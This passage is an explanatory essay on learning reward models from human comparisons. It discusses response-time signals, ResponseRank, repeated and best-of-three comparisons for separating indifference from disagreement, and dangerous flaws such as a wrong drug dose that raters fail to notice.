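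In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice. Even 0.035 bits is little, and reading two long answers adds delays unrelated to preference.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups comparisons by rater, sorts each group by speed, and trains the reward model to give faster choices a wider gap between the two responses' rewards. It doesn't convert seconds into utility. The loss depends only on the order within each group, so differences in reading speed between raters don't affect it. When each group contains a single comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on all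 the data while using 61–83% of it.

When Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on human comparisons of chatbot responses from MultiPref, the times were a poor signal. Raters' stated strength of preference helped little, and agreement between raters was more useful. But agreement is the same share of choices that the log-odds already measure, so it is also high for flaws that are easy to see.

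### Several answers from the same rater

With only one comparison per rater, we can't tell indifference from firm disagreement between raters. If each rater instead judges two equivalent pairs, indifferent raters make the same choice both times only half the time, while raters with firm preferences always do, even if they disagree with each other.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences if the preferences have a suitably simple structure. Developers could then choose between maximising average utility and favouring responses with broad approval. But this can require a very large number of raters. The raters with log-odds of 5 and 0 choose A both times in 61.8% of cases, and those with 50 and −0.03 do so in 62.1%. Telling these figures apart reliably would take roughly 100,000 raters.

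Asking for the best of three responses gives similar information. Suppose that B and C are near-copies, and that raters split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. If every choice is random, raters pick each response a third of the time. If half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B and C, raters pick A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that best-of-three choices identify such patterns almost completely under suitable conditions.

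Neither method separates a strong preference from consistent choices, or provides a common unit for different people's utilities.

### Flaws that no rater notices

If two medical answers differ only in a drug dose, and no rater notices that one dose is ten times too high, the raters would pay nothing to replace the dangerous answer. They would give both answers the same rating and call the pair a tie if they could. If they had to choose, their choices would split evenly, however often developers asked them.

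Response times would not help either. To a rater who doesn't know the correct dose, the two answers look equally good, so the choice takes as long as any other tie. Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to detect, but the people judging tilted bars could see the angles and found larger differences easier to judge.
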